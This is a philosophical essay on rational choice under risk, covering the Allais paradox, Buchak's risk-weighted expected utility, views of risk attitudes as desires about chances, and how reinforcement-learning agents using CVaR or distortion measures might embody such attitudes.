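In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices, the first between A and B and the second between C and D:

| Option | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
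|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| B | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| C | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| D | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. They will probably get nothing from either A or B, so they may as well try for A's bigger prize. D guarantees them a million, and C would put that at risk.

No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring A to B means that

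0.1u(5) + 0.9u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.1u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

Preferring D to C means that

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.1u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and taking 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.1u(5) + 0.01u(0).

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are. In each choice, both options have an 89% chance of the same outcome, and the two choices differ only in that outcome, which is nothing in the first and $1 million in the second. Under the independence axiom, a shared outcome must not affect which option the agent prefers. The argument uses only two preferences and assumes nothing about the agent's psychology, so it is a problem for both realists and constructivists.

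### Small bets and large ones

Buchak also uses a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a woman would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If her utility curve explains this, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money, which hardly anyone would do.

The reason is that small amounts of curvature add up. If she refuses the bet, the next $110 must add less utility than the last $100. An extra dollar is therefore worth at least 9% less to her at the top of that $210 range than at the bottom. The same drop occurs over each further $210, so if she became $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was before. Even enormous prizes can therefore add very little utility.

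Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, thinks Rabin's result is less damaging to a theory of one person at one time. The result assumes that the person would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, whereas Armendt might refuse it today but would accept it if he had another $100,000. Another version of Rabin's result assumes refusal only over a limited range of wealth: someone who refuses to risk $100 for $105 at any wealth below $350,000 must, at $340,000, refuse to risk $4,000 for $635,670. Armendt replies that a range this wide probably includes some level at which the person would accept the small bet. He doesn't claim that curved utility explains all caution, and the Allais contradiction doesn't depend on wealth in this way.

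### What beliefs and values leave open

Buchak's own argument starts from what an agent has to decide when it chooses a means to its ends.

1. It has to judge how much it values each outcome. Its utility function represents this.
2. It has to judge how likely each option is to lead to each outcome. Its probabilities represent this.
3. These judgements do not fix a choice. Two people who agree on both may still disagree about whether a likely moderate sum or an unlikely large one better serves the aim of getting money.
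4. So the agent also has to settle how to structure the realisation of its aims: how much risk of something worse it will accept for a chance of something better.
5. Rationality doesn't dictate one answer to this, just as it doesn't dictate one set of desires.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. A defender of expected utility theory will say the first two judgements do fix the choice, because the agent should take whatever does best on average. Buchak responds that this rule is already an answer to the question in step 4 and needs its own argument. An agent that gambles once gets one of the outcomes and not their average, so it isn't obvious that only the average should matter.

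Her formula adds a *risk function*, r, to utilities and probabilities. List the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ. The value of the gamble is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where r never falls as the probability rises, r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The agent starts from what it is sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

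With linear utility and r(p) = p², the running gamble is worth 3, as before. A gamble that pays 2 with probability ½, and 4 and 6 with probability ¼ each, is worth 2 + (½)² × 2 + (¼)² × 2 = 2.625, although it pays 3.5 on average. The agent also gives more weight to improving the worse outcome. Raising the 6 in the running gamble to 7 adds ¼ to its value, while raising the 2 to 3 adds ¾. For a risk-neutral agent, either change would add ½.

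The same risk function, p², permits the Allais choices. Buchak's illustration gives $0, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2. D is then worth 1 and C about 0.99, while A is worth 0.02 and B about 0.012, so the agent chooses D over C and A over B. But these choices also depend on the utilities. If $5 million had five times the utility of $1 million, C would be worth 1.02 and the agent would choose it over D. With p², the agent makes the Allais choices only if $5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million, so it must also value extra money less as it gets richer.

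Rabin's problem disappears even with linear utility. At even odds, the p² agent refuses to risk $100 to gain $110, but it will risk $1,000 for any gain above $3,000. That is still very cautious, and other critics think p² is already extreme.

Armendt questions whether an agent should apply one risk function to every gamble. One gamble might be between +10 and −10 units of utility, and another between plus and minus a billion, where the worst outcome is something like slow death by torture. Buchak's theory requires the agent to weight the probabilities in the same way for both. Because the amounts are already utilities, the curvature of the utility function can't explain any extra caution about the larger gamble. Armendt asks why that extra caution would be irrational. If it isn't irrational, a single risk function is too simple a description of how an agent pursues its ends.

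### A million dollars is also a gamble

People mostly want money as a means, and what it leads to is uncertain. Expected utility theory can still give $1 million a fixed utility, equal to the average utility of what might follow, but Buchak's theory can't. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) illustrates this with a gamble that has equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. An agent with the risk function p² values it at 5/9. If we first combine the 0 and 1 into a smaller gamble, which the agent values at ¼ on its own, and use that value in their place, we get 4/9 instead. To get the right answer, we have to apply the risk function to outcomes the agent cares about for their own sake, so we can't tell how an agent pursues its ends, in Buchak's sense, without knowing what they are.

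Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines her treatment of the Allais choices. They replace each sum of money with a bell curve of how well life might go, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where $1 million adds 1. With the risk function p², the million in D is worth about 0.887 and C about 0.900, so the agent takes C. A standard deviation of 0.1 and a slightly more cautious risk function can restore the usual pattern, but this requires the agent to be almost perfectly certain that life with the million would turn out better than the life they would otherwise expect.

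In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) answers that the curves need not be symmetrical. A million dollars makes the worst outcomes less likely without ruling them out, and a life without it has a small chance of going very well. With suitably lopsided curves and utilities, the p² agent makes the Allais choices without being so absurdly certain. She also thinks people take the thought experiment at face value, as a choice between fixed goods.

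There is little evidence about why people make the Allais choices. Buchak cites a study by Adam Oliver that replaced money with health outcomes. Of 38 people, 14 made the Allais choices, and 7 of those explained both of their answers. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons that suggested their view of what counts as a loss had shifted, and three mixed the two. So people can make these choices for different reasons, and Buchak's account probably describes some of them.

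### Neither a belief nor a desire

The p² agent gives the better result of a fair coin toss a weight of only ¼, whichever side of the coin produces it. The weight comes from the result's rank, not from a belief that the result is unlikely. Suppose the agent gets 6 on heads and 2 on tails. Heads has a weight of ¼, but if we swap the prizes, it has a weight of ¾. The agent values both bets at 3, so it is indifferent between them, as anyone who thinks the coin is fair should be. Someone who believed that heads was unlikely would prefer to get the 6 on tails.

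A person who believed the coin was biased against her whichever side she bet on would make the same choices, but the p² agent has no such belief. Buchak proves that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, weaker than those of expected utility theory, those preferences determine one probability function, one risk function, and the agent's utilities, apart from their scale and zero point.

According to Buchak, the risk function is neither a belief nor a desire. We try to make our beliefs fit the world and the world fit our desires, but the risk function doesn't describe how the world is or how the agent would like it to be. Nor is it a wish for more or less risk. Stefánsson and Bradley disagree and treat risk attitudes as desires about chances.

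The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares risk attitudes to ways of sharing goods among people. If an agent takes the running gamble, half of its possible future selves get 2 and half get 6. The risk function sets the weight of the better-off selves, and with p² the worse-off half gets three quarters of the total weight. The comparison makes it easier to see how a weighting could differ from the goods it weights. It doesn't settle the dispute, though, because someone who favours the worse off may want fairness for its own sake.

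### The same weights in a machine

The distortion measures described earlier give each quantile of a return distribution a weight φ(u). When utility is linear, this is another way of calculating Buchak's formula. The chance of doing at least as well as the outcome at quantile u is 1 − u, so the weight on that quantile is the slope of the risk function at 1 − u:

φ(u) = r′(1 − u).

The slope of p² is 2p, which gives φ(u) = 2(1 − u), the same weighting as before. An engineer who has an agent choose by a distortion measure has therefore given it a risk function, at least for single choices. Dabney and colleagues' implicit quantile agent also keeps Buchak's three ingredients separate. Its rewards represent how good each outcome is, its network predicts how likely the outcomes are, and its designer can change the risk weighting without changing either. If a machine can have a risk attitude that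 is a way of pursuing ends, this agent is a good candidate.

Other risk measures fit less well. The entropic measure is equivalent to expected utility with an exponential utility function. Mean minus variance can value a gamble below its worst outcome, which no risk function allows. For example, it led an agent to refuse a free gamble that paid either 0 or 10.

CVaR is a distortion measure, though an unusual one. With α = ⅔, its risk function is 0 for every probability up to ⅓, which is why the CVaR agent ignores any improvement in the best third of outcomes. The function then rises in a straight line to 1. At ½ it equals ¼, the same as p², so both agents value the running gamble at 3.

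CVaR conflicts with Buchak's idea of means and ends. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that Buchak wants any improvement in a possible outcome to count for something, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability, so the risk function must rise everywhere. CVaR never ranks an improved gamble below the original, but it can rank them equal. It is hard to call CVaR a strategy for getting food when it gives some of the food no weight. Mixing in a little of the ordinary average solves the problem by giving every quantile some weight. Théate and Ernst's agent uses a mixture like this, so it meets Buchak's requirement for single choices.

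Easwaran shows that even extreme caution can pass the test. The *maximin* rule ranks gambles by their worst outcome alone, so it ranks an even chance of 2 or 6 equally with an even chance of 2 or 600. Easwaran lets the weights grow without limit, for example with the function −log(1 − p), so that the worst outcome gets infinite weight. An agent with this function still takes a sure 2.01 over any gamble that might yield 2. But when two gambles have the same worst outcome, the agent compares the rest using finite weights, so it prefers the gamble with a chance of 600.

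Such agents can differ from each other. Suppose one gamble pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another pays 0, x or 2 with equal probability. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them when x is 1. An agent with the logarithmic function is indifferent when x is about 0.83, and one with a function based on tangents when x is about 0.73. Neither of these last two agents will trade off the worst case against anything, but the tangent-based one is more cautious in this comparison. Easwaran's rule breaks two of Buchak's axioms, both meant to rule out infinite weights, while classic maximin breaks six.

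### Same ends, different choices

A risk attitude might be a way of pursuing ends even if Buchak is wrong about expected utility theory. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally, however many he has eaten. He prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 0 or 100. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, values cookies the same way but takes the gamble. The Monster would gamble if the sure amount were below 45, and the Aficionado would if it were below 50. Thoma argues that they have the same ends and that neither is irrational, since risk neutrality is only one of the permissible ways to pursue those ends.

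Both cousins could obey every axiom of expected utility theory. The theory would then assign the Monster a curved utility function and the Aficionado a straight one, even though they value cookies identically. So when we infer a utility function from an agent's choices, some of its curve may come from how the agent pursues its ends rather than from the ends themselves. The curved-utility agent that turned down the running gamble could be like Alice, who has less use for each extra unit, or like the Cookie Monster, because the formula −1/x is the same in either case.

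Thoma criticises a proposal for helping people who violate expected utility theory. Some economists would fit a person's choices with a model that includes probability weights and extra sensitivity to losses. They would then discard both as biases and recommend whatever maximises expected utility under the utility function that remains. Thoma grants that violating the theory is a mistake. But a cautious person who corrected the mistake herself might well remain cautious, whereas the economists would make her risk-neutral without asking her. Thoma prefers to use the expected utility model that stays closest to the person's actual choices.

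There is some evidence that the model separates ends from caution. Thoma cites studies that compared measured utilities with people's judgements, made without any risk involved, of how strongly they preferred one outcome to another. Utilities measured with probability weights matched these judgements, but those measured with plain expected utility theory did not. We should expect this if part of people's caution lies in the weights. However, one of the main studies used only gambles with two outcomes, both gains.

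The case for permissiveness depends heavily on intuitions about examples. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a patient who values every remaining year of life equally and must choose between losing 2 years for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble loses 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient would take it. The p² agent would treat it as equivalent to losing 3.42 years and accept the sure loss. Neither choice seems irrational. But it is hard to imagine valuing the eighteenth lost year no more than the first, or the hundredth cookie as much as the first. Readers who can't do so will find caution reasonable because of diminishing marginal value, rather than because of the patient's attitude to risk.

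### One gamble or a hundred

The p² agent's value for a gamble is also the average worse result of two independent tries. Two tries at the running gamble give 6 both times only one time in four, so the worse result averages 3. This makes it easy to work out what happens when the agent considers many gambles together and cares only about the total:

| Number of gambles | Value per gamble |
|---|---|
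| 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 3.65 |
| 100 | 3.89 |

Good and bad results increasingly cancel out, so the value approaches the average of 4. If the alternative is a sure 3.5 each time, the agent refuses every gamble when it considers them one by one but accepts ten as a package.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, bases an objection to Buchak's theory on this kind of effect. On common assumptions about choice over time, rational agents are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action. The theory then recommends roughly what expected utility theory does, so it isn't a real alternative. If agents may instead group their decisions however they like, the theory no longer captures a steady disposition, since the same agent will be cautious or not depending on the grouping. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, argues that such objections do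 not defeat theories that allow risk aversion.

The cancelling depends on having many independent gambles of similar size. If the p² agent has a hundred small gambles and one that pays 2,000 or 6,000, it still values the large one at about 3,000. Someone deciding whether to have a dangerous operation may have nothing else at stake that could average it out. The objection is more serious for an agent that makes thousands of similar choices, like a foraging bird or a program playing a video game.

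### Paying not to know

The p² agent can also change its mind as events unfold, as it did in the earlier coin-toss example. In a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed argues that this leads the agent to waste money.

Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100 to decide what option C in the Allais choices pays. A 1 pays nothing, 2 to 11 pay $5 million, and anything higher pays $1 million. With the utilities used above, the p² agent prefers D, the sure million. Before choosing, it can find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, C and D both pay $1 million. If it isn't, C has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $5 million, which the agent values at about 1.65, more than the sure million, so it will choose C. The agent knows this in advance, and by its current preferences choosing C would be a mistake, so it will pay a small fee not to find out. An expected utility maximiser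 who preferred D would still be willing to take D after hearing the answer, so it would refuse to pay and end up richer by the amount of the fee.

Buchak replies that the agent hasn't passed up a better option. It can't really choose to find out and then take D, because it knows it would take C. She adds that true information can mislead. If the number is 1, learning that it is 11 or lower makes the agent far more confident of a $5 million prize that it won't get.

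Ahmed is not persuaded. He thinks an option is available whenever the agent would take it if it wanted to. He compares the agent to a man who would like one glass of wine but drinks none, because he knows the first will make him want a second. Ahmed also finds it strange to avoid information you know you won't regret having, whatever it turns out to be.

An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it avoids the problem, because it would take D whatever answer it heard. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, nobody can exploit such an agent with a clever series of choices. People may find it difficult to be this resolute, but the precommitted agents described earlier were designed to be.

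These objections are mainly about whether Buchak's agents are rational. An agent that pays to avoid information may be pursuing money badly, but money could still be all it wants. *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning* (Thalos 2017) makes the more basic objection that neither expected utility theory nor its numerical rivals adequately explain what makes an option a means to an end. If so, finding a risk function that fits an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent has a strategy. The asymmetric learner, for example, only lowers its estimates faster than it raises them. For gambles with two outcomes, its settled estimates match Buchak's formula exactly, with linear utility and r(p) = p/(3 − 2p), even though it has never weighed a safe option against a chance of something better.

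## Is a risk attitude a desire in its own right?

Hansson's gambler refuses to stake his only copy of a book for a chance to win more copies, because extra copies are nearly worthless to him. Someone else might refuse the same bet because they dislike risk. Stefánsson and Bradley think this dislike is a desire like any other, but about how chances are distributed rather than about books or money. If they are right, caution can be one of the things an agent ultimately wants. Buchak denies that a dislike of risk is a desire at all.

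Expected utility theory gives both people the same curved utility for books, and constructivists about utility see no problem with this. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that we also use utility to explain choices and to advise people, and for those purposes it matters why someone chooses as they do. An adviser who thought the gambler was afraid of risk might sell him insurance he doesn't need.

### Making the world fit

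Buchak's argument relies on *direction of fit*, the idea that we try to make our beliefs fit the world and the world fit our desires. Stefánsson and Bradley use the same idea to argue that a risk attitude is a desire. Suppose Bob values every dollar equally but prefers a sure $5 to an even chance of $0 or $10. He would rather live in a world where he has the $5, and he tries to bring that about by turning down bets and hedging the ones he already has. Risk-averse people try to spread goods evenly across the ways things might turn out, so that they get something tolerable whatever happens, while risk-seeking people try to concentrate goods in fewer possibilities. Buchak says the risk function describes how an agent structures the realisation of its aims, and Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this is just how the agent *wants* to structure it.

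This argument strongly supports the claim that a risk attitude is not a belief, but gives weaker support to the claim that it is a final end. Someone who grinds coffee beans also makes the world fit a desire, but wants the ground beans only as a means. A risk-neutral agent changes the world too, by taking every bet with a high enough average value, yet in Stefánsson and Bradley's own theory, chances matter to that agent only as means. Stefánsson and Bradley therefore need another way to identify an agent that cares about chances for their own sake.

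### Valuing chances

Stefánsson and Bradley extend the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which agents have desires about *propositions*, statements that may be true or false. They add propositions about chances, such as "there is an even chance of getting 2 or 6", so that an agent can value the chances as well as the food.

The usual assumption is that chances have no value of their own. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, call one consequence of this *Chance Neutrality*: once you know how things turned out, it shouldn't matter to you what the chances were. If you have won a lottery, learning that your chance was one in ten billion should not make winning any better or worse. They prove that Chance Neutrality leads to risk neutrality about value. For the running gamble, the proof goes like this:

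1. The value of a prospect is the average of its values in each way it might turn out, weighted by how confident the agent is of each.
2. An agent who knows the chances should match its confidence to them. (The philosopher David Lewis called this the *Principal Principle*.) So the agent is 50% confident of getting 2 and 50% confident of getting 6.
3. By Chance Neutrality, getting 2 is worth the same whether or not the agent knows that it came from the gamble, and so is getting 6.
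4. The gamble is therefore worth the average of the values of 2 and 6. If the agent values amounts linearly, that is 4.

An agent that values amounts linearly but puts the gamble at 3 must reject one of the first three steps. Stefánsson and Bradley's agent rejects the third, and can do so in different ways:

| Agent | Value of getting 2 from the gamble | Value of getting 6 from the gamble | Value of the gamble |
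|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-neutral | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Dislikes having been at risk | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Minds the risk only if it loses | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Both cautious agents still maximise an average, but unlike the chance-neutral agent, they count the risk as part of each outcome they average.

Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen (2021), in *The intrinsic value of risky prospects*, prove that the value of a prospect in this theory splits into two parts. For both cautious agents, the gamble has an *instrumental* value of 4, from the amounts it may lead to, and an *intrinsic* value of −1, from its chances. They also show that the intrinsic values of all the prospects an agent thinks it might face must average zero when weighted by how likely it thinks each is. This is because the −1 comes from comparing an amount won in the gamble with the same amount when the agent doesn't know where it came from. So an agent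 that dislikes the chances in some of these prospects must like the chances in others.

### Does the risk still matter afterwards?

On this theory, a cautious agent that values amounts linearly still cares about the risk after it knows the result. Stefánsson and Bradley give two examples to show that such an attitude can be reasonable.

The first is a mountaineer who values climbs partly because they are dangerous. She doesn't want to die or be injured, and she avoids climbs that are too dangerous, but a climb with no danger is worth little to her. Once she is safely down, it still matters to her that the danger was real. In the other example, a father plans to give a spare watch to one of his children. Another son doesn't particularly want the watch but is outraged at being passed over. The father decides to toss a coin for it, which satisfies the son. Even if the son loses, he will think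 it better to have had a fair chance than none.

Stefánsson and Bradley argue that the mountaineer wants the danger itself, and doesn't just accept it for the sake of excitement or pride. They say she would not value a simulated climb nearly as much, even if it were just as exciting, and that her pride depends on her thinking that facing real danger is worthwhile. For the son, having a chance is part of being treated fairly, not a cause of it, much as keeping quiet was part of being civil in the earlier example of a realizer desire.

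These are convincing examples of people who care about chances for their own sake. But the mountaineer wants risk and the son wants fairness, and neither is cautious. Ordinary caution about money may not work the same way. Suppose an investor reluctantly takes the running gamble and wins 6. If she dislikes having been at risk, as in the second row of the table, her 6 is worth no more to her than a 5 whose origin she doesn't know. Few investors would say that. The third row is more believable, since people who lose a bet often wish they had played safe.

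An investor might deny both. She might say that a result of 6 or 2 is worth the same to her however she got it, and that she still wouldn't take the gamble again. If she also believes that the odds are even, she must reject the first step of the proof, that a prospect is worth the average of its possible results, as Buchak's agents do. For someone like her, caution applies only to choices under uncertainty and doesn't affect how she values a result once she knows it.

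### Allais and Ellsberg

An agent that values chances can make the Allais choices, taking the sure $1 million in one pair of options and the gamble on the bigger prize in the other. With the utilities used earlier (0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million), the sure million is worth 1 and the option with a 1% chance of nothing averages 1.09. If the agent's dislike of that option's chances subtracts 0.1 whatever the outcome, the option is worth 0.99 and the agent takes the sure million. If it doesn't mind the chances in the other pair, it will still gamble on the bigger prize there.

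The agent could instead mind only the case in which it turns down a sure million and gets nothing. Because that happens just one time in a hundred, the outcome would need a value below −9, which makes it more than nine times as bad as the million is good.

Unlike Buchak's theory, this one also covers *ambiguity aversion*, the preference for known chances over unknown ones that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Stefánsson and Bradley use a simple version with two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. A bet on either coin pays $10 if it lands heads. Most people are equally confident of heads with either coin, yet people tend to pay more for the bet on the fair one. Buchak's formula gives the two bets the same value, because each wins with probability ½. Some philosophers count that in her favour because they think ambiguity aversion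 is irrational.

Stefánsson and Bradley point out that the two bets give you different chances. The fair coin gives you a half chance of $10. The trick coin gives you either a certainty of $10 or no chance of it. In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, Bradley (2016) proposes that chances, like money, can have diminishing marginal value. Suppose a zero chance of the prize is worth 0, a half chance is worth 0.6, and certainty is worth 1. The bet on the fair coin is then worth 0.6, and the bet on the trick coin is worth the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5.

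This explanation is awkward for the idea that caution is a desire about chances, because it implies that this person's attitude to chances makes her seek risk. If she values money linearly, $5 is worth 0.5 to her, and she would rather bet on the fair coin than take a sure $5. To prefer the sure $5 to the fair coin, and the fair coin to the trick coin, she also needs a curved utility for money, so that $5 is worth, say, 0.7. Her caution then comes entirely from how she values money, and her attitude to chances reduces it.

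The reverse also holds. Suppose Bob values money linearly and prefers a sure $5 to a half chance of $10. He must then value that half chance less than half as much as $10 for certain, so he should prefer the trick coin, where his chance is either 0 or 1, to a fair coin.

Stefánsson and Bradley accept that both curves, one for the value of money and one for the value of chances, are needed to describe many people. They discuss data from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which the median person valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. We can tell from these figures how people trade money for chances, but not the shape of either curve on its own. If both curves flatten out, but at different rates, one person can overvalue small chances, undervalue large ones and still prefer the fair coin. This is a simple explanation of several puzzling choices. But for bets on a single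 prize, it explains the caution of ambiguity-averse people in the same way as the expected utility theory that Stefánsson and Bradley set out to correct.

### Building the risk into the outcome

In *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew combines risk attitudes with expected utility in another way. He argues that £50 from a safe option and £50 from a risky one are different outcomes, so an agent may give them different utilities. An agent that seems to follow Buchak's formula can then be maximising expected utility over these more detailed outcomes.

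Take the probability-weighting agent, which gives the worse result of the running gamble a weight of ¾ and the better result ¼, although they are equally likely. Pettigrew moves the difference into the utilities:

1. Start with the utility of each amount when the agent gets it for certain, which is 2 or 6.
2. Multiply it by its weight in Buchak's formula divided by its probability. The factor is 1.5 for the worse result and 0.5 for the better one.
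3. Getting 2 from the gamble now has a utility of 3, and so does getting 6 from it. The average is 3, as before.

Pettigrew thinks these adjustments make sense. A cautious agent that gets the low amount from a gamble was guaranteed at least that much and had a chance of more, so it values the amount more than it would as a gift. If it gets the high amount, it knows it was lucky and values the amount less. But with these numbers, the agent doesn't care whether it wins or loses.

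Pettigrew developed the argument in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2016), and Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, objects that the new utilities don't rank the outcomes consistently. Utility has no natural zero point, so adding 2 to the utility of every amount shouldn't change anything that matters. But it does change how the agent ranks winning and losing:

| Utilities of a sure 2 and a sure 6 | 2 from the gamble | 6 from the gamble | Average | Which result is better? |
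|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Winning |
| 2 and 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| 4 and 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Losing |

In every row the gamble is worth the same as a sure 3, so all three sets of utilities predict the same choices. If there is a fact about whether the agent would rather win or lose, these utilities can't represent it. Buchak concludes that they mix up two attitudes: how much the agent values an outcome and how much weight it gives to worse outcomes. This is a good reason not to infer the agent's ends from Pettigrew's utilities, though it doesn't refute his claim that the preferences fit the form of expected utility theory.

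### Can redescription explain anything?

A common worry is that this strategy could make any preference look rational. Suppose a bird prefers an even chance of 2 or 6 to an even chance of 3 or 7. If we can give any utility to "2 from this gamble" and "6 from this gamble", we can say that the bird especially likes amounts that come from the first gamble. We could also attribute almost any beliefs about the odds to the bird and adjust the utilities to compensate. We then couldn't use its choices to predict what it will do with other gambles.

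Pettigrew avoids this by requiring the same risk function to set the adjustments for every gamble. An agent's preferences then determine its probabilities and, once we choose a scale, its utilities. His theory rules out the bird's preference for the worse gamble, as before. But it now allows exactly the same preferences as Buchak's, so no choice between gambles could show which theory describes the agent correctly.

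Stefánsson and Bradley are more permissive than Buchak, because they place no general limit on the shape of an agent's desires about chances. Someone might value any gamble less by a fixed amount, say 1, because she dislikes gambling. She would then choose a sure 4 over an even chance of 4 or 4.5, even though the gamble can't give her less than 4. Buchak's theory rules out this preference. Stefánsson and Bradley can say that her choice makes sense if she dislikes gambling enough, because she cares about more than the amounts.

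In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) accepts that some redescriptions are too easy. He thinks a good one should pick out something people plausibly care about and help to predict their choices in other situations. By this standard, he finds it reasonable to suppose that people care about how their income compares with their neighbours', but he isn't yet sure about feelings of regret. He thinks caring about chances meets it, because it also explains why people want fair procedures and why they value success more when they might have failed.

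The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether "redescription" is the right word, because it suggests that the correct description of an outcome lists only material goods and that adding anything more alters it. But there is no obvious reason to start with such a list.

Bradley and Schwarz show that it can be legitimate to count chances among the things an agent cares about. Whether this is right for a particular agent depends on what else the agent does. The son in the watch example complains about unfairness, and the mountaineer seeks out real danger. If the only sign that someone cares about chances is that he turns down gambles, Buchak's explanation fits him just as well.

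### Wanting to be safe, or pursuing things safely

Buchak also objects that redescription mixes up means and ends. In her theory, options are means and outcomes are ends, and only the ends have utilities to begin with. A redescribed outcome such as "6 from the gamble" combines an end, getting 6, with a means, the gamble.

Pettigrew replies that people often care about how an outcome comes about. Following Bernard Williams, he points out that someone may reasonably think a death is worse if she caused it. He sees no reason to treat choices about money differently. But there may be a relevant difference, because someone who has killed a person will go on caring that she did it, while the investor who says that 6 is 6 has stopped caring where her money came from.

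Buchak can make a similar reply to Stefánsson and Bradley. She can accept that cautious people want to pursue their aims safely, but say that this is a preference about means, so it doesn't follow that safety is a further aim alongside others such as money and health. Caution is a standard that a cautious person uses to choose between means. It isn't an ordinary instrumental desire, because she needn't think that playing safe will bring her more of anything.

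However, a preference about how to pursue other ends can itself be an end. *Rational Powers in Action IV* gives the example of a football fan who turns away from a match to look after his child. His desire for the child's welfare need not be stronger at that moment than his desire to watch. He also has a higher-order end, roughly to put his child's welfare before supporting his team. In the same way, a person could have the end of pursuing her other ends safely. But she could also be cautious without having made caution one of her aims.

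If caution is a desire about particular chances, it may also vary from one good to another. Stefánsson and Bradley mention a professional gambler who cares only about average winnings in a casino but is extremely careful with his health. Buchak's theory gives him one risk function for everything, but she could still explain his behaviour by giving him a steeply curved utility for health, so the example is only suggestive.

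### Three theories of desire and a CVaR agent

The argument so far has been about people, who can say what they care about. Whether a machine's risk attitude is a desire depends more on what a desire is. An agent might receive ordinary rewards for food, learn accurate return distributions, and pick the option with the best CVaR at ½. It would score the gamble at 2, the average of the worst half of the gamble's outcomes, and take the sure 4.

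One theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. The CVaR agent seems to desire safety in this sense, because it reliably acts to improve the worst half of its possible outcomes and isn't mistaken about the odds. The asymmetric learner is less clear, because we could treat its estimate of 3 as a false belief about the gamble's average and explain its choice without any desire for safety. But even for the CVaR agent, it is hard to tell from this theory what the agent desires, because it would behave the same way if it wanted food and safety, or if it wanted only food and pursued it cautiously.

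Another theory is that to desire something is to *see it as good*. The agent scores the sure 4 above the gamble, and one could take this as a simple way of seeing the sure 4 as better. Many philosophers would require more than a score, such as a capacity to recognise reasons. Even if a score is enough, the agent scores whole options and has no separate score for safety, so at most it sees the safe option as good, rather than safety itself.

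On Schroeder's theory, which Nomy Arpaly shares, wanting something for its own sake means representing it as a reward that drives learning. The CVaR agent's reward depends on food and not on how risky an option was, so the agent wants food for its own sake but not safety. It represents the spread of its returns, but uses that information only to choose between options.

An engineer could change that by subtracting a quarter of the gap between the highest and lowest returns the agent expects from an option from its reward whenever it takes that option. For the running gamble, the penalty is 1, so the agent collects a total of 1 if it loses and 5 if it wins, just like the agent in the earlier table that dislikes having been at risk. If it chooses by average reward, it values the gamble at 3 and takes the sure 4. Its representation of the spread now affects the reward it learns from, so on Schroeder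 and Arpaly's theory it dislikes risk for its own sake.

Rewarding an agent for staying above a target, as some methods for optimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) do, would not be enough to make its risk attitude a desire in its own right. The agent would want to avoid falling short, which is a desire about amounts rather than chances.

The engineer could also keep the penalty and make the agent choose by the *best* half of its possible results. It would then score the gamble at 5 and take it over the sure 4. The theories now disagree in the opposite direction:

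| Agent | Disposed to act for safety? | Sees safety as good? | Represents safety as a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, chooses by worst half | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Penalty for spread, chooses by average | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Penalty for spread, chooses by best half | No | Doubtful | Yes |

The last agent resembles a compulsive gambler, who may hate the risk every time and still place the bet. Schroeder and Arpaly can say that the gambler wants safety for its own sake but that something else controls what he does. Someone who identifies desires with dispositions to act has to find some other behaviour that reveals this desire, such as the gambler asking a friend to keep him out of the casino.

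## What evidence could show where a risk attitude lies?

Choices are imperfect evidence of what an agent wants. A compulsive gambler may hate risk, but anyone who saw only his bets would conclude that he loves it. Choices can still rule out some explanations. For example, choices in two more gambles are enough to tell apart the three agents that value an even chance of 2 or 6 at 3.

### Two more gambles

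Suppose an experimenter keeps the amounts the same and raises the chance of 6 from 0.5 to 0.9.

- The curved-utility agent's expected utility is 0.1 × (−1/2) + 0.9 × (−1/6) = −0.2, which is also the utility of a sure 5.
- The probability-weighting agent values the gamble at 2 + 0.9² × 4 = 5.24.
- The asymmetric learner's estimate stops drifting when 0.9 × (6 − V) = 3 × 0.1 × (V − 2), which gives V = 5.

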